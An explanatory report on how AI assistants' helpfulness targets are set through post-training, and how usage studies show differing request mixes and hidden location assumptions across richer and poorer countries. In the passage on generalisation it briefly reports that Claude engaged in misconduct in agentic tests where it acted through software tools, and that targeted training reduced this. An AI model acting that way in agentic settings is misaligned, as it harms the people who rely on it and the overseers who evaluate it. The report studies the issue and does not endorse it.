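# Whose requests define a helpful AI assistant: regional differences in use and the goals models are trained on

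## What is a helpful assistant trained to do, and where do regions come in?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers requests that people type in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a program that learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing. The company behind the assistant then trains the model again to answer requests well, using example requests and judgements about which answers are good. It matters where these requests and judgements come from, because people in different countries ask for different things and can need different answers.

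In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 2024 and found that schooling made up a larger share of use in poorer countries, while leisure made up a larger share in richer ones. An invented example of this contrast is a student in Malawi who wants help with a chemistry assignment and an office worker in Denmark who wants ideas for a fantasy novel.

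Suppose two people, one in Mexico City and one in Madrid, both ask in Spanish for the national emergency phone number. The right answer is 911 in Mexico and 112 in Spain. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) includes one reply to this question that gave only "911". The user's location is an example of hidden context, which is a fact about the user that changes the best answer but does not appear in the request. Location can also affect medical advice. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports that adding one sentence placing the user in the United States raised the share of answers recommending the emergency room from 20% to 97% in Chinese and from 0% to 73% in Hindi, with 30 answers per condition. In English the share rose from 30% to 40%, which could be chance. A small change is what one would expect if the model had already assumed the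 user was American. The experiment cannot show which advice was right for which users.

The example of the student and the office worker concerns which requests a model learns to serve, and that of the two Spanish speakers concerns what counts as a good answer to the same request in different places. A company can get one right and the other wrong. Training on thousands of Malawian chemistry assignments would not help a model answer the caller in Madrid, and an assistant that always knew its user's country might still explain chemistry badly. So evidence that people in poorer countries ask for more help with schoolwork does not by itself show that they get worse answers.

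### From text model to assistant

After its initial training on text, a language model continues the text it is given rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through assistant training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped. This difference comes from post-training, the stage after initial training that teaches a model to behave as an assistant.

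Post-training usually begins with people writing example answers they would like to see, which the model learns to imitate. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 requests for this step (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

Much of what makes an answer good is easier to recognise than to write down, so the next step is to collect preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers a person or a model judged better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gathered them. A paid worker typed a request, saw two answers, picked the better one and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

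From these choices the company trains a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The scores have a definite meaning. If one answer scores Δ points more than another, the predicted probability that a judge prefers it is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

so a gap of one point means a 73% chance and a gap of two points an 88% chance. The judge in this formula is someone like the people who supplied the choices. Bai and colleagues are careful about this: they trust the scores to predict what users will prefer only "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution".

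In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers to each of a large set of requests, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert describes the requests for this step as "representative of tasks the model should be good at". Someone has to choose those tasks, and one ready source is existing customers' requests.

A model can take over much of the judging from people. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a method from Anthropic in which people supply a written list of principles but no labels for harmful answers. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and learns from the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers, and its choices become the preference data for reinforcement learning. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported for Bloomberg that the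 company uses its current written principles both to produce training material and to rank answers. People still write the principles, and a model still has to interpret them.

Lambert also describes a newer kind of training, which uses tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but taste and custom still affect which tasks a developer chooses. Much of what people ask for, such as a condolence letter or advice about a landlord, can't be checked this way.

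Testing is the last step, and it shapes the earlier ones because developers keep the changes that improve test results. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT mainly by having their own contractors rate its answers to requests from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. The contractors preferred its answers to those of the older GPT-3 about 85% of the time. This is a strong result, but it covers only those customers' requests and those contractors' judgements. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and themselves.

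The helpfulness target is whatever this training and testing actually reward as a useful answer, and the harmlessness target is whatever they reward as avoiding harm, including decisions about when to refuse. Either target can differ from what the company says it wants.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

Companies' stated goals for AI assistants often amount to making them helpful, honest and harmless. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, defined an AI system as "aligned" with people if it has these three qualities. The researchers, at Anthropic, chose the words because they are simple and memorable, but also called them "subtle and ambiguous criteria".

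Askell and colleagues explained each word but left much open. A helpful assistant attempts the task as concisely and efficiently as possible and asks for details it lacks. But a student who needs to learn a method may be better off with a long answer than a short one. An honest assistant gives accurate information and is right 80% of the time when it expresses 80% confidence. A harmless assistant avoids offence and politely refuses to aid dangerous acts, though they wrote that what people consider harmful "will vary across people and cultures". In an appendix, they also ask towards whom the assistant should have these qualities, which the three words don't specify.

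Models therefore have to learn what "helpful" means from examples. In that first paper the examples were 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, which two of the researchers wrote without much planning and placed in front of the user's request. A few months later Bai and colleagues let paid workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Most of the data came from workers based in the United States, and when the researchers picked out a preferred group, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of it. The team had also tried workers from other countries and found the quality considerably lower in spot checks, but did not study this systematically. When researchers and workers judged the same pairs of answers, they agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so the words alone plainly did not determine which answer was better.

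Longer definitions help up to a point. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that Anthropic now trains on, divides helpfulness into what users immediately want, their deeper goals, the unstated standards an answer should meet, their right to decide for themselves, and their wellbeing. This is a much richer account than "concise and efficient", and nothing in it is specific to one country. Its examples are narrower. Four of the five headings have one about computer code, and the fifth has a request for a synonym and an essay that needs better flow. The examples don't limit the definition, but a reader from elsewhere might wonder what the unstated standards are for a letter to a village head, which the document leaves to the model's judgement.

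Even honesty, which sounds easy to define, means different things to different people. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read short statements by 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common demand, at 49%. Some of these people meant claims backed by expert sources, some meant hearing all sides, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. The same answer could satisfy one group and annoy another. All the participants were English-speaking online workers and their statements averaged 40 words, so the study probably understates the variety of views.

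### Request mix, region and dominant market

A request mix is the share of each kind of request in a particular collection, such as 20% coursework and 30% coding. It depends on how the collection was put together. Suppose one country sends 95 of every 100 requests and 10% of its requests are coursework, while another sends the remaining five and 60% of its requests are coursework. The pooled mix is 12.5% coursework, close to the first country's 10%. This is usage weighting, in which each population counts in proportion to how much it uses the product. Daepp and Slaughter avoided it by sampling at most 250 users per country, which is why small and poor countries are visible in their results.

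"Region" is harder to define, and studies define it inconsistently. They commonly use internet addresses, which usually show the country a request came from. This method misclassifies travellers and anyone whose connection runs through a server abroad. In *Location, Location, Generation*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent questions from Canada through such servers and got Gemini to recommend British supermarkets in one session and Australian ones in another. An address also doesn't show how long someone has lived in a place or which country's rules apply to their problem. And a national label hides differences within the country, such as those between a capital and a farming district.

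Language is an imprecise substitute for location when a dataset doesn't record where users are. Mor-Lan and colleagues point out that French is an official language in 29 countries, from Switzerland to Haiti. English is an even less precise guide. Daepp and Slaughter found far more English in Asian and African conversations than the languages spoken there would predict, particularly where models handled the local languages poorly. A count by language would group many of those users with Americans.

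Assistants make the same mistake when they use language to guess where someone is. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) asked seven models 60 questions on topics such as taxes and labour protections, in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of their English answers and China's rules in 53.3% of their Chinese ones. A Chinese student in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese could get a fluent explanation of China's system instead of Germany's.

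The World Bank groups countries by average income per person, which is useful for comparing poorer countries with richer ones. But each group combines countries with quite different laws, languages and schools. The groups also don't show an individual user's income. Daepp and Slaughter included only people with at least five conversations in 2024, and someone in a low-income country who was using a chatbot regularly that early probably had an above-average income for that country.

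The dominant market is the country, or group of countries, that supplies the largest share of the requests or judgements behind a given assistant. It need not be the United States, and it may differ between requests and judgements, since a product could draw most of its requests from one country and hire most of its judges in another. It is unlikely to be a poor country. Daepp and Slaughter cite an estimate that low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024.

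### The worry and the main doubt

If a company takes its training requests from those who use the product most, and its judges from one or two countries, then "helpful" comes to mean helpful to the dominant market. People elsewhere get an assistant with more practice at tasks they seldom bring, and when it has to guess their circumstances, it assumes those of users in the dominant market. These wrong assumptions are well documented, but there is less direct evidence that other users' tasks are neglected. *LUCid* (2026) reports that models with no information about the user mostly assumed an American or other Western setting for questions that depend on location. Mor-Lan and colleagues asked 32 models questions in 11 languages other than English, and 50% of the replies contained the American answer, compared with the 26% that coincidence would explain. Versions with instruction training, a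 part of post-training, leaned further towards the United States than the same models without it, which suggests that training a model to be an assistant is partly responsible. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave the correct local answer but added the American one unnecessarily, a milder error than replacing the local fact with the American one, which happened in 6.5%.

The main reason to doubt that a skewed request mix matters is that training carries over to requests it never included. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages although its training data contained very few, and contractors who had supplied no training data preferred its answers about as often as those who had. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports a more striking case, in which Claude was trained on a small set of chats where it advised users about ethical dilemmas. Its rate of misconduct then fell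 to zero in very different tests, where the model itself faced the dilemma and acted through software tools. If training carries over that far, a model trained on American code and Danish fantasy novels may also do well with Malawian chemistry, and a skewed request mix matters only under particular conditions. Products can also supply missing facts. Chen and Koudas found that when an application declared the user's city, ChatGPT included it in every search it made for "near me" questions; without a declared location, it asked for a ZIP code or city 63% of the time. (They tested small models through the developers' interface, and the consumer products may behave differently.) These are serious objections, but they are stronger for some failures than for others. A declared location can correct a wrong emergency number, but it does not show what a Malawian examiner expects to see in a worked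 answer. A general habit of following instructions will not supply that knowledge either, unless the model's training included it somewhere.

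## How do researchers find out what people ask?

Researchers measure what people ask by collecting conversations and sorting them by type of request. Either step can make two countries look more or less alike than they are. AI companies hold almost all the conversations, so outside researchers work with logs from free research sites, statistics that the companies release, or chat histories that users provide.

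### Open logs

A conversation log is a record of what users typed to an assistant and what it answered. The best-known public collection, WildChat, comes from a website that gave free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their conversations recorded and published anonymously. The first release had over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and an expanded one runs to July 2025. Another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has about a million conversations from a site where people compare models.

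Anyone can read the conversations in WildChat, so researchers who doubt someone else's categories can sort them again. WildChat also records the time, the language and a location based on the user's internet address, but not the user's age or occupation.

However, its users are unusual because they had to find a research site. They also knew that strangers might read what they typed, so they may have left out some private matters. Poor countries barely appear. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, in an early draft of *How People Use ChatGPT*, counted 944,046 American conversations in the expanded collection. Egypt, with 27,708, was the only African country among the 20 with the most conversations.

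In the draft, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also compared WildChat with ChatGPT histories that 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated to them, and reported that WildChat overstates programming four- to sevenfold. That range comes from India and Brazil only. Programming made up 34.4% of Indian conversations in WildChat and 7.6% of the donated Indian ones, a ratio of 4.5. For Brazil, the shares were 17.3% and 2.4%, a ratio of 7.2. The draft has no comparison for Nigeria and Pakistan because they were not among WildChat's 20 largest countries.

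In the September 2026 version, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) left out the comparison and the ratio and wrote only that open collections are skewed towards technical users, which is the safer claim. The donors are not a neutral baseline, since technical help made up 8.5% of their conversations against 14% in OpenAI's global figures. The WildChat sample covered only people with at least ten conversations, and it ended months before the donated histories did, while technical requests were becoming a smaller part of use. The skew towards technical users is credible, but the "four- to sevenfold" ratio is specific to these two samples.

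Some of the draft's other WildChat results are hard to accept as representative of whole countries. Fiction writing made up 40% of British conversations, and writing of all kinds made up 86% of Vietnamese ones. The Vietnamese figure comes from 258 users who averaged 229 conversations each, so a few very active people or automated scripts could account for much of it.

### One country's open logs

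Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, analysed 37,845 WildChat conversations whose recorded country was Australia. English accounted for 61% of them, Persian for 11% and Chinese for 6%. The researchers read this mix as a sign of how multilingual Australia is. But a few prolific Persian speakers could also produce the high Persian share, as could people abroad whose connections ran through Australian servers. The draft by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reports that 259 frequent users supplied about a third of WildChat's Australian conversations.

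Comparisons with other sources are just as difficult. Ma and colleagues classified 61% of the Australian conversations as work-related, against 37% in OpenAI's global statistics. They also sorted 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of several other countries, and the American share was 51%. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from WildChat or from how they applied the categories, and only part of it from Australia. Their definition of work also included academic tasks, which other studies count separately. Changes over time are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Self-expression, a category that includes small talk and personal reflection, stayed below 10% for most of 2023 and 2024, then reached 60% in June 2025. Australians may have grown more comfortable confiding in ChatGPT, or the site may have attracted different visitors.

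Open logs are much better for showing what requests look like. Ma and colleagues found 1,288 conversations, or 3.4%, that referred explicitly to Australian matters, such as refunds under Australian Consumer Law, the ranking used for university admission and job applications to Australia Post. These requests clearly need Australian answers, but the count misses others that do too. Someone in Perth who asks about a refund without naming the country needs the same law, so 3.4% is closer to a minimum than an estimate of how many requests need Australian answers.

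### Company statistics

OpenAI has far more conversations than any research site, but it publishes only statistics about them. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. According to an earlier edition of *Download data and methodology*, the company drew a random sample of 100,000 messages each month. Software removed personal details and detached each message from its account, then a language model assigned it to preset categories without any researcher reading the text.

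These figures describe ordinary users better than WildChat can, though some groups are missing. OpenAI left out business accounts and its coding tool Codex, and warns that it probably understates business and technical use as a result. It also left out people who had opted out of having their messages used for training, and anyone who gave an age under 18. The age limit matters for comparisons of schoolwork between regions because it removes secondary-school pupils who gave their real age.

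Outsiders can download the statistics and recalculate from them, but they can't check any label against the message behind it. The same is true of Anthropic's reports on Claude, which also consist of summary statistics. Daepp and Slaughter, who had access to Microsoft's data, could test their categories by reading Copilot conversations stripped of personal details. They deleted the conversations afterwards, so nobody can now sort them differently.

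Privacy protections also limit what companies publish about small countries. OpenAI adds random noise to its published figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. Suppose a sample contains 50 messages from a small country, five of them about coursework. Adding or subtracting five messages could double the coursework share or reduce it to zero. The same noise would barely change the share in a country with 20,000 messages. Companies therefore tend to withhold figures for places with little data, which often have few people or little AI use.

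The number of countries left out depends on the measure. When OpenAI first published country-by-country usage data in August 2026, *From asking to doing* covered 144 countries for changes in use per person, 126 for the share of messages involving images and other media, and 111 for trends in users' ages. The country map in the February 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Signals data* included only countries with at least five million people, which excluded Namibia and Jamaica. Daepp and Slaughter used a milder rule, dropping countries with fewer than 50 users, which left 227 countries and territories.

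### Data donation

In data donation, users export their chat histories and agree to share them with researchers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited donors through Clickworker, a platform that pays people for small online tasks. Participants downloaded their ChatGPT archive, and a program on their computer removed names and contact details before they uploaded it. They also gave their age and gender, which OpenAI would otherwise have to guess from first names or take from account details. The study collected 202,590 conversations going back to December 2022.

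The method has an advantage over WildChat because most of these conversations took place before the user had heard of the study. It also lets researchers follow the same person for years, so they can tell whether a change in overall use comes from people changing their habits or from new users with different habits.

But donors are people willing to sell their chat history. In this study, two thirds were men, few had salaried office jobs, and many were students. They were recruited on a site for earning money online, and, as might be expected, questions about earning money online were common. People who use AI through WhatsApp or Google's Gemini do not appear. Donors also counted unequally in the pooled results, because a quarter of them had 15 conversations or fewer and another quarter had at least 193.

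Earlier donation studies were smaller and covered richer places. The draft by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describes one with 300 people who used their European data rights to obtain their histories, and another with 82 adults in the United States.

Outsiders can check this research more fully than company statistics, but less fully than WildChat. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella released the labels for each conversation, their instructions to the models and their analysis code, but not the text of the conversations. Several years of someone's questions about illness, work and family can identify that person even without a name. Academics can apply to see part of the text under an agreement that forbids them to identify anyone.

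### Sorting the conversations

Researchers cannot read 200,000 conversations themselves, so they have a language model sort them, usually into a fixed list of categories called a taxonomy. OpenAI's taxonomy has 24 topics in seven groups. It puts translation under Writing, tutoring under Practical Guidance and mathematics under Technical Help. The list makes studies easy to compare, but it is coarse. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that Practical Guidance does not separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice. OpenAI used 53 categories in a later analysis, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, so its own figures are not always comparable.

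Several studies sort work requests with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in different occupations. Ma and colleagues used its list of 332 work activities, and the most common result was "unclear", at 18.7%. The list also describes paid American occupations, so while it fits the work of a programmer in Bangalore fairly well, it fits the work of a family that grows its own food poorly.

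Daepp and Slaughter instead took their categories from economists' research on how people spend their time: schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care and leisure. A model first read all of a user's sampled conversations and wrote a short profile, for example that the user seemed to be a nursing student, then used it to label each conversation. The profiles made the labels considerably more accurate, since a question about the heart could be homework for one person and curiosity for another. But mistakes in a profile may also spread to the labels. For example, if a profile wrongly describes someone as a student, the model could label many of their ambiguous questions as schooling.

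Clustering groups similar conversations without using preset categories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a model to turn each conversation into a list of numbers, so that conversations with similar meanings got similar numbers. A program then grouped the conversations into 500 small clusters per country and merged these into about 50 larger ones. The researchers used models to suggest names for the clusters and reviewed the suggestions. This revealed uses that don't show up in OpenAI's list of categories, such as translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan.

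Clustering makes countries hard to compare because the groups differ from country to country. Brazil had 36 clusters and Pakistan had 53, so the average Brazilian cluster holds a larger share of conversations whatever people talk about. To compare countries, the researchers had to combine the clusters into ten broad themes by matching words in the clusters' names, which brings back a fixed list.

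Results also depend on whether a study counts messages or conversations. In the Australian data, tutoring conversations averaged 3.1 turns and translations 1.4, so counting messages gives tutoring more than twice as much weight, relative to translation, as counting conversations does.

### The same 100 conversations, sorted twice

An invented example shows how much the choice of taxonomy can matter. Take 50 conversations from each of two regions:

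| Request | OpenAI group | Time-use category | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an essay for class | Writing | Schooling | 16 | 4 |
| Write a story for fun | Writing | Leisure | 4 | 16 |
| Solve a maths assignment | Technical Help | Schooling | 12 | 3 |
| Work out fantasy football scores | Technical Help | Leisure | 3 | 12 |
| Explain a topic before an exam | Practical Guidance | Schooling | 12 | 3 |
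| Give tips for learning the guitar | Practical Guidance | Leisure | 3 | 12 |

Both regions have 40% Writing, 30% Technical Help and 30% Practical Guidance under OpenAI's groups. Classifying the same conversations by time use shows that schooling makes up 80% of them in Region A and 20% in Region B. OpenAI's 24 finer topics would reveal some of this difference, because fiction has its own topic, but the maths assignment and the football scores would both still count as mathematical calculation.

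Both taxonomies are valid, but they suit different decisions. The first would help a developer decide whether a model needs more practice at arithmetic, and the second whether it should explain a method or just give the result. Two regions could also use AI equally for schoolwork but differ completely by OpenAI's groups, if students in one mostly wrote essays and students in the other mostly did maths.

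### How reliable are the labels?

Even with a fixed list, people disagree about where a conversation belongs. Researchers measure this with a statistic called kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means that the raters agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree.

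Daepp and Slaughter each labelled the same 756 conversations without seeing the model's answers. They chose the same category for 69.8%, compared with about 24% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of about 0.6, meaning they got about three-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The reported kappa is also about 0.6 when the model is included as a third rater, though all three chose the same category for only 56% of conversations.

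They also report a kappa of 0.743 between the model's labels and the human consensus. This is a good result, but it covers only the easier conversations, where the two researchers had already agreed. The model's labels matched theirs on 80.5% of those. Across all the conversations, its labels matched one researcher's 73.8% of the time and the other's 64.8%, so it performed about as well as a third person would have. The remaining disagreement comes largely from overlap between the categories, since a conversation about learning Python could be schooling, work or a hobby.

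If these mistakes are random, they mostly make countries look more alike, though a large difference can still show. Mistakes that depend on language are a bigger problem because they can create a difference that isn't real. Daepp and Slaughter don't report agreement separately by language. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report it by country, based on about 50 conversations from each that one of them labelled. Kappa ranged from 0.76 in Nigeria to 0.90 in India for sorting conversations into work, coursework and personal use, and from 0.44 in Nigeria to 0.72 in Brazil for identifying whether the user was asking for information, wanted a task done or was expressing something.

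OpenAI's topic labels have had less scrutiny than their wide use would suggest. The company tested them on conversations from WildChat, whose users are unusual. According to a blog review, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, the test used 149 conversations, and agreement between the human raters on the topic was only 0.46. Ma and colleagues applied the same categories to Australian data without testing them again.

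Roy Chowdhury and Garimella labelled the same 202,590 conversations differently in the two versions of their donation study and reached different conclusions. For the draft, they had a model label each conversation as a whole, and reported that the share in which users hand over a task had risen from below 20% in early 2023 to between 30% and 35% by late 2025. For the September 2026 version, they used a different model, labelled every message, took the majority label for each conversation and revised the definition of expression. They then concluded that handing over tasks had not grown and that expression had risen to about a fifth of use. When one of them checked a sample by hand, only 35% of the conversations that the model had labelled as expression belonged in that category, so they treat the reported share of expression as an upper limit.

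## How do requests differ between richer and poorer countries?

Schoolwork makes up a larger share of the use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Anthropic's Claude in poorer countries, while leisure and personal matters make up a larger share in richer ones. The two companies' results conflict on paid work. OpenAI has the most users but has published less about how use varies with national income, so its ChatGPT figures are mainly useful for checking results for individual countries, especially India. All these studies used a language model to classify conversations, so small differences are less reliable than large ones.

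### Who uses AI most

Usage weighting gives the most influence to the countries whose people use a product most. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, measured how much each country uses Claude, drawing on a million conversations from free and Pro accounts between 4 and 11 August 2025. Their Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI) compares a country's use with its number of people aged 15 to 64:

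$$\text{AUI} = \frac{\text{country's share of Claude conversations}}{\text{country's share of the working-age population}}$$

An AUI of 1 means a country uses Claude as much as expected for its working-age population. Singapore had an AUI of 4.57 and Canada 2.91, while Indonesia had 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Singapore therefore had roughly 20 times as many conversations with Claude per working-age person as Nigeria. The index doesn't measure what people talked about or how much they used other assistants.

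The denominator seems to cover only part of the world, probably because it leaves out countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. India supplied 7.2% of the conversations. Dividing that by its ratio of 0.27 implies that India has about 27% of the working-age population, but its true share of the world's is below a fifth.

People in richer countries tend to use Claude more. Among countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample, 1% higher GDP per working-age person was associated with about 0.7% more use per person, and income accounted for 71% of the variation in use per person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another uses Claude about five times as much per person. Anthropic (2026) found the same relationship in data from November 2025, and no sign that low-use countries had begun to catch up in the three months between the samples.

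OpenAI reports that the number of ChatGPT users has grown fastest in Africa, Asia and countries with low scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. But Daepp and Slaughter cite Microsoft figures showing that, by the second half of 2025, AI adoption was rising twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South. Both can be true, because OpenAI measured growth relative to each region's starting level in July 2023. If use rises from 1% to 5% of people in one country and from 20% to 50% in another, it has grown faster in the first country in relative terms, but the gap between them has widened from 19 percentage points to 45.

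OpenAI's country data has a similar limitation. It ranks countries by messages per person, so it doesn't show how far one country is behind another. OpenAI reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose furthest in the ranking in the second quarter of 2026, but none of the three is a low-income country.

### Schoolwork and leisure

Daepp and Slaughter's study of Bing Copilot covers the most countries. It includes 686,722 conversations from 54,841 users between April and September 2024, when the product was free in over 200 countries. The researchers sorted the conversations into their five time-use categories and then worked out each person's main purpose, so their country figures are shares of users. In two thirds of countries, schooling was the main purpose of most users.

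They then compared these shares with national income using Spearman's rank correlation. This involves ranking the countries from poorest to richest, ranking them again by the share of users who mainly do schoolwork, and comparing each country's two positions. If $d$ is the difference between a country's two ranks and $n$ is the number of countries, then, with no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

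A result of +1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other, and 0 means they have no tendency to rise or fall together.

A rank correlation measures how consistently schoolwork declines as income rises, but not the size of the decline. For example, suppose the shares of users who mainly do schoolwork in five invented countries, listed from poorest to richest, are 60%, 50%, 55%, 40% and 30%. The correlation is −0.9 because only the second and third countries are out of order. It would also be −0.9 if the shares were 42%, 40%, 41%, 39% and 38%.

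Daepp and Slaughter found these correlations with income per person:

| Main purpose | Rank correlation with national income |
|---|---|
| Household tasks | +0.76 |
| Leisure | +0.69 |
| Personal care | +0.52 |
| Paid work | −0.38 |
| Schooling | −0.64 |

All five correlations are too strong to be plausibly due to chance, but they differ in importance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that goes with the other. This share is 41% for schooling and 48% for leisure. It is only 14% for paid work, so there are many poor countries with little paid-work use and many rich ones with a lot. Household tasks have the strongest correlation but matter least to the overall mix, since household tasks and personal care together were the main purpose for fewer than 10% of users.

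Each country also counts once, whatever its population, so a small island territory affects the result as much as India does. This weighting suits a comparison of countries, but the result doesn't describe the average person in the poorer half of the world.

Counting people by their main purpose might make schoolwork more prominent than counting conversations would, because people who use the assistant for schoolwork tend to use it mostly for that. More Copilot users had at least one leisure conversation (68%) than at least one about schooling (58%). But among those who ever used it for schooling, 58% devoted most of their conversations to it, compared with 31% of those who ever used it for leisure. A user in a poor country whose main purpose is schoolwork may well ask about films too.

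Anthropic's January 2026 results are a useful check because they come from a different product and count conversations instead of people. The sample was about a million conversations from 13 to 20 November 2025, on free and paid consumer accounts. Of these, 46% were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal purposes. Coursework made up a larger share in poorer countries, with the highest share in Indonesia, while personal use made up a larger share in richer countries. The comparison again included only countries with at least 200 conversations, which left fewer than 120 and excluded many of the poorest.

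The same pattern appears on Copilot in 2024 and on Claude in late 2025, despite different categories and units, so it is the best-supported difference between richer and poorer countries. Neither company has shown that it holds within a country. Richer Nigerians, for example, might use AI for schoolwork more than poorer ones do, since they are more likely to be at university.

OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Indian requests about education and learning were nearly twice the global median. People aged 18 to 24 sent just under half of India's messages, compared with about a third worldwide. The difference in educational use is much smaller on Claude. Anthropic's brief on India, which draws on the November 2025 sample, reports that coursework made up 20.9% of Indian use, compared with 19.3% globally.

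Anthropic now samples conversations every day, and its June 2026 edition reports that personal use rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. The shift is largest in high-income countries, so a study that sampled only weekdays would tend to understate how much more personal use there is in rich countries. The edition doesn't repeat the comparison of coursework, work and personal use by national income.

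### The dispute over paid work

The negative correlation in the Copilot study means that paid work was more often users' main purpose in poorer countries. Anthropic's January analysis of Claude use found instead that work conversations were more common in richer countries. Anthropic's own publications are not fully consistent on this either, as the India brief cites the same January report for the finding that countries with lower income per person tend towards "work and coursework over personal use".

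Arithmetic may explain the inconsistency within Anthropic's publications. The three shares must add up to 100%, so a large coursework share leaves less room for the other two. Suppose that two countries have these mixes:

| | Coursework | Work | Personal | Work as a share of everything except coursework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer country | 40% | 36% | 24% | 60% |
| Richer country | 10% | 45% | 45% | 50% |

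Work makes up a larger share of total use in richer countries, but poorer countries have the larger work share when coursework is excluded. Either group could therefore accurately be called more work-oriented, depending on whether coursework is counted. India only partly fits the pattern for poorer countries. Work makes up 65% of its use outside coursework, compared with 57% globally, but its work share of total use is also above average, at 51.3% against 46%.

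This can't explain why Anthropic's and Microsoft's results differ, since both measured work as a share of all use. But the two studies define work differently. In the Microsoft study, Daepp and Slaughter counted job searches, teaching, and personal projects that might improve someone's earning potential, such as building a website, as work. Under Anthropic's labels, a young person's unpaid website could count as personal use or coursework. If such projects are more common in poorer countries, Microsoft's definition would raise those countries' work share.

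Who pays for which product could also push the two results in opposite directions. Daepp and Slaughter suggest that people with paid work in rich countries may have moved to subscription products, which would lower the work share of the free Copilot there. Anthropic suggests that free Claude accounts may suit coursework better than demanding work such as software engineering. People who can afford a subscription would then bring more work to Claude, raising the work share in rich countries. Neither company has tested its suggestion, but the two suggestions together show how the same income gap could produce both results even if people everywhere needed the same things from AI at work.

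The dates of the Copilot and Claude studies also matter. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* summarises an OpenAI study of more than a million chats, which found that work and personal requests were about equal in June 2024, but that 73% of use was unrelated to work a year later. The Copilot data comes from the beginning of that period and the Claude data from after it. In India, work was the main use of ChatGPT until early 2025, and OpenAI now puts it at about 35% of messages, compared with 30% globally. If countries made this shift at different times, the relationship between a country's income and its use of AI for paid work could have changed direction between the Copilot and Claude studies.

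India therefore has an above-average share of work use on both Claude and ChatGPT, but one country is not enough to show whether people in poorer countries generally use AI more or less for paid work. That remains unknown, and a developer would be unwise to assume either.

### Coding and local specialities

Appel and colleagues reported that coding made up over half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. They suggested that countries tend to start with coding and take up a wider range of uses as adoption grows, but their evidence for this pattern is weak. Adoption, as measured by the AUI, accounted for less than 1% of the variation across countries in the share of computing and mathematical tasks. A relationship at least that strong would arise by chance about 39% of the time if none existed. The relationship for education was even weaker. Of the four task groups they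 plotted, only office and administrative tasks had a statistically clear relationship with adoption, making up a larger share of use in countries that used Claude more.

India's preference for coding is much better supported. In the November 2025 sample, software-related tasks made up 45.2% of its Claude use, the highest share of any country, followed by Vietnam with 42.1% and Egypt with 39.2%. Over half of India's conversations came from Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi, which are centres of its software industry or close to them. OpenAI put Indian coding questions at nearly three times the global median, but doesn't make clear whether this refers to coding messages per user or their share of all messages. It found the most intense use of its coding tools in Telangana and Karnataka, home to Hyderabad and Bangalore, though this comparison covers only paying subscribers. Still,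 the Indian result holds on two products with very different users. It reflects India's software industry more than its income level, so it is a poor guide to what people want in Malawi or Bolivia.

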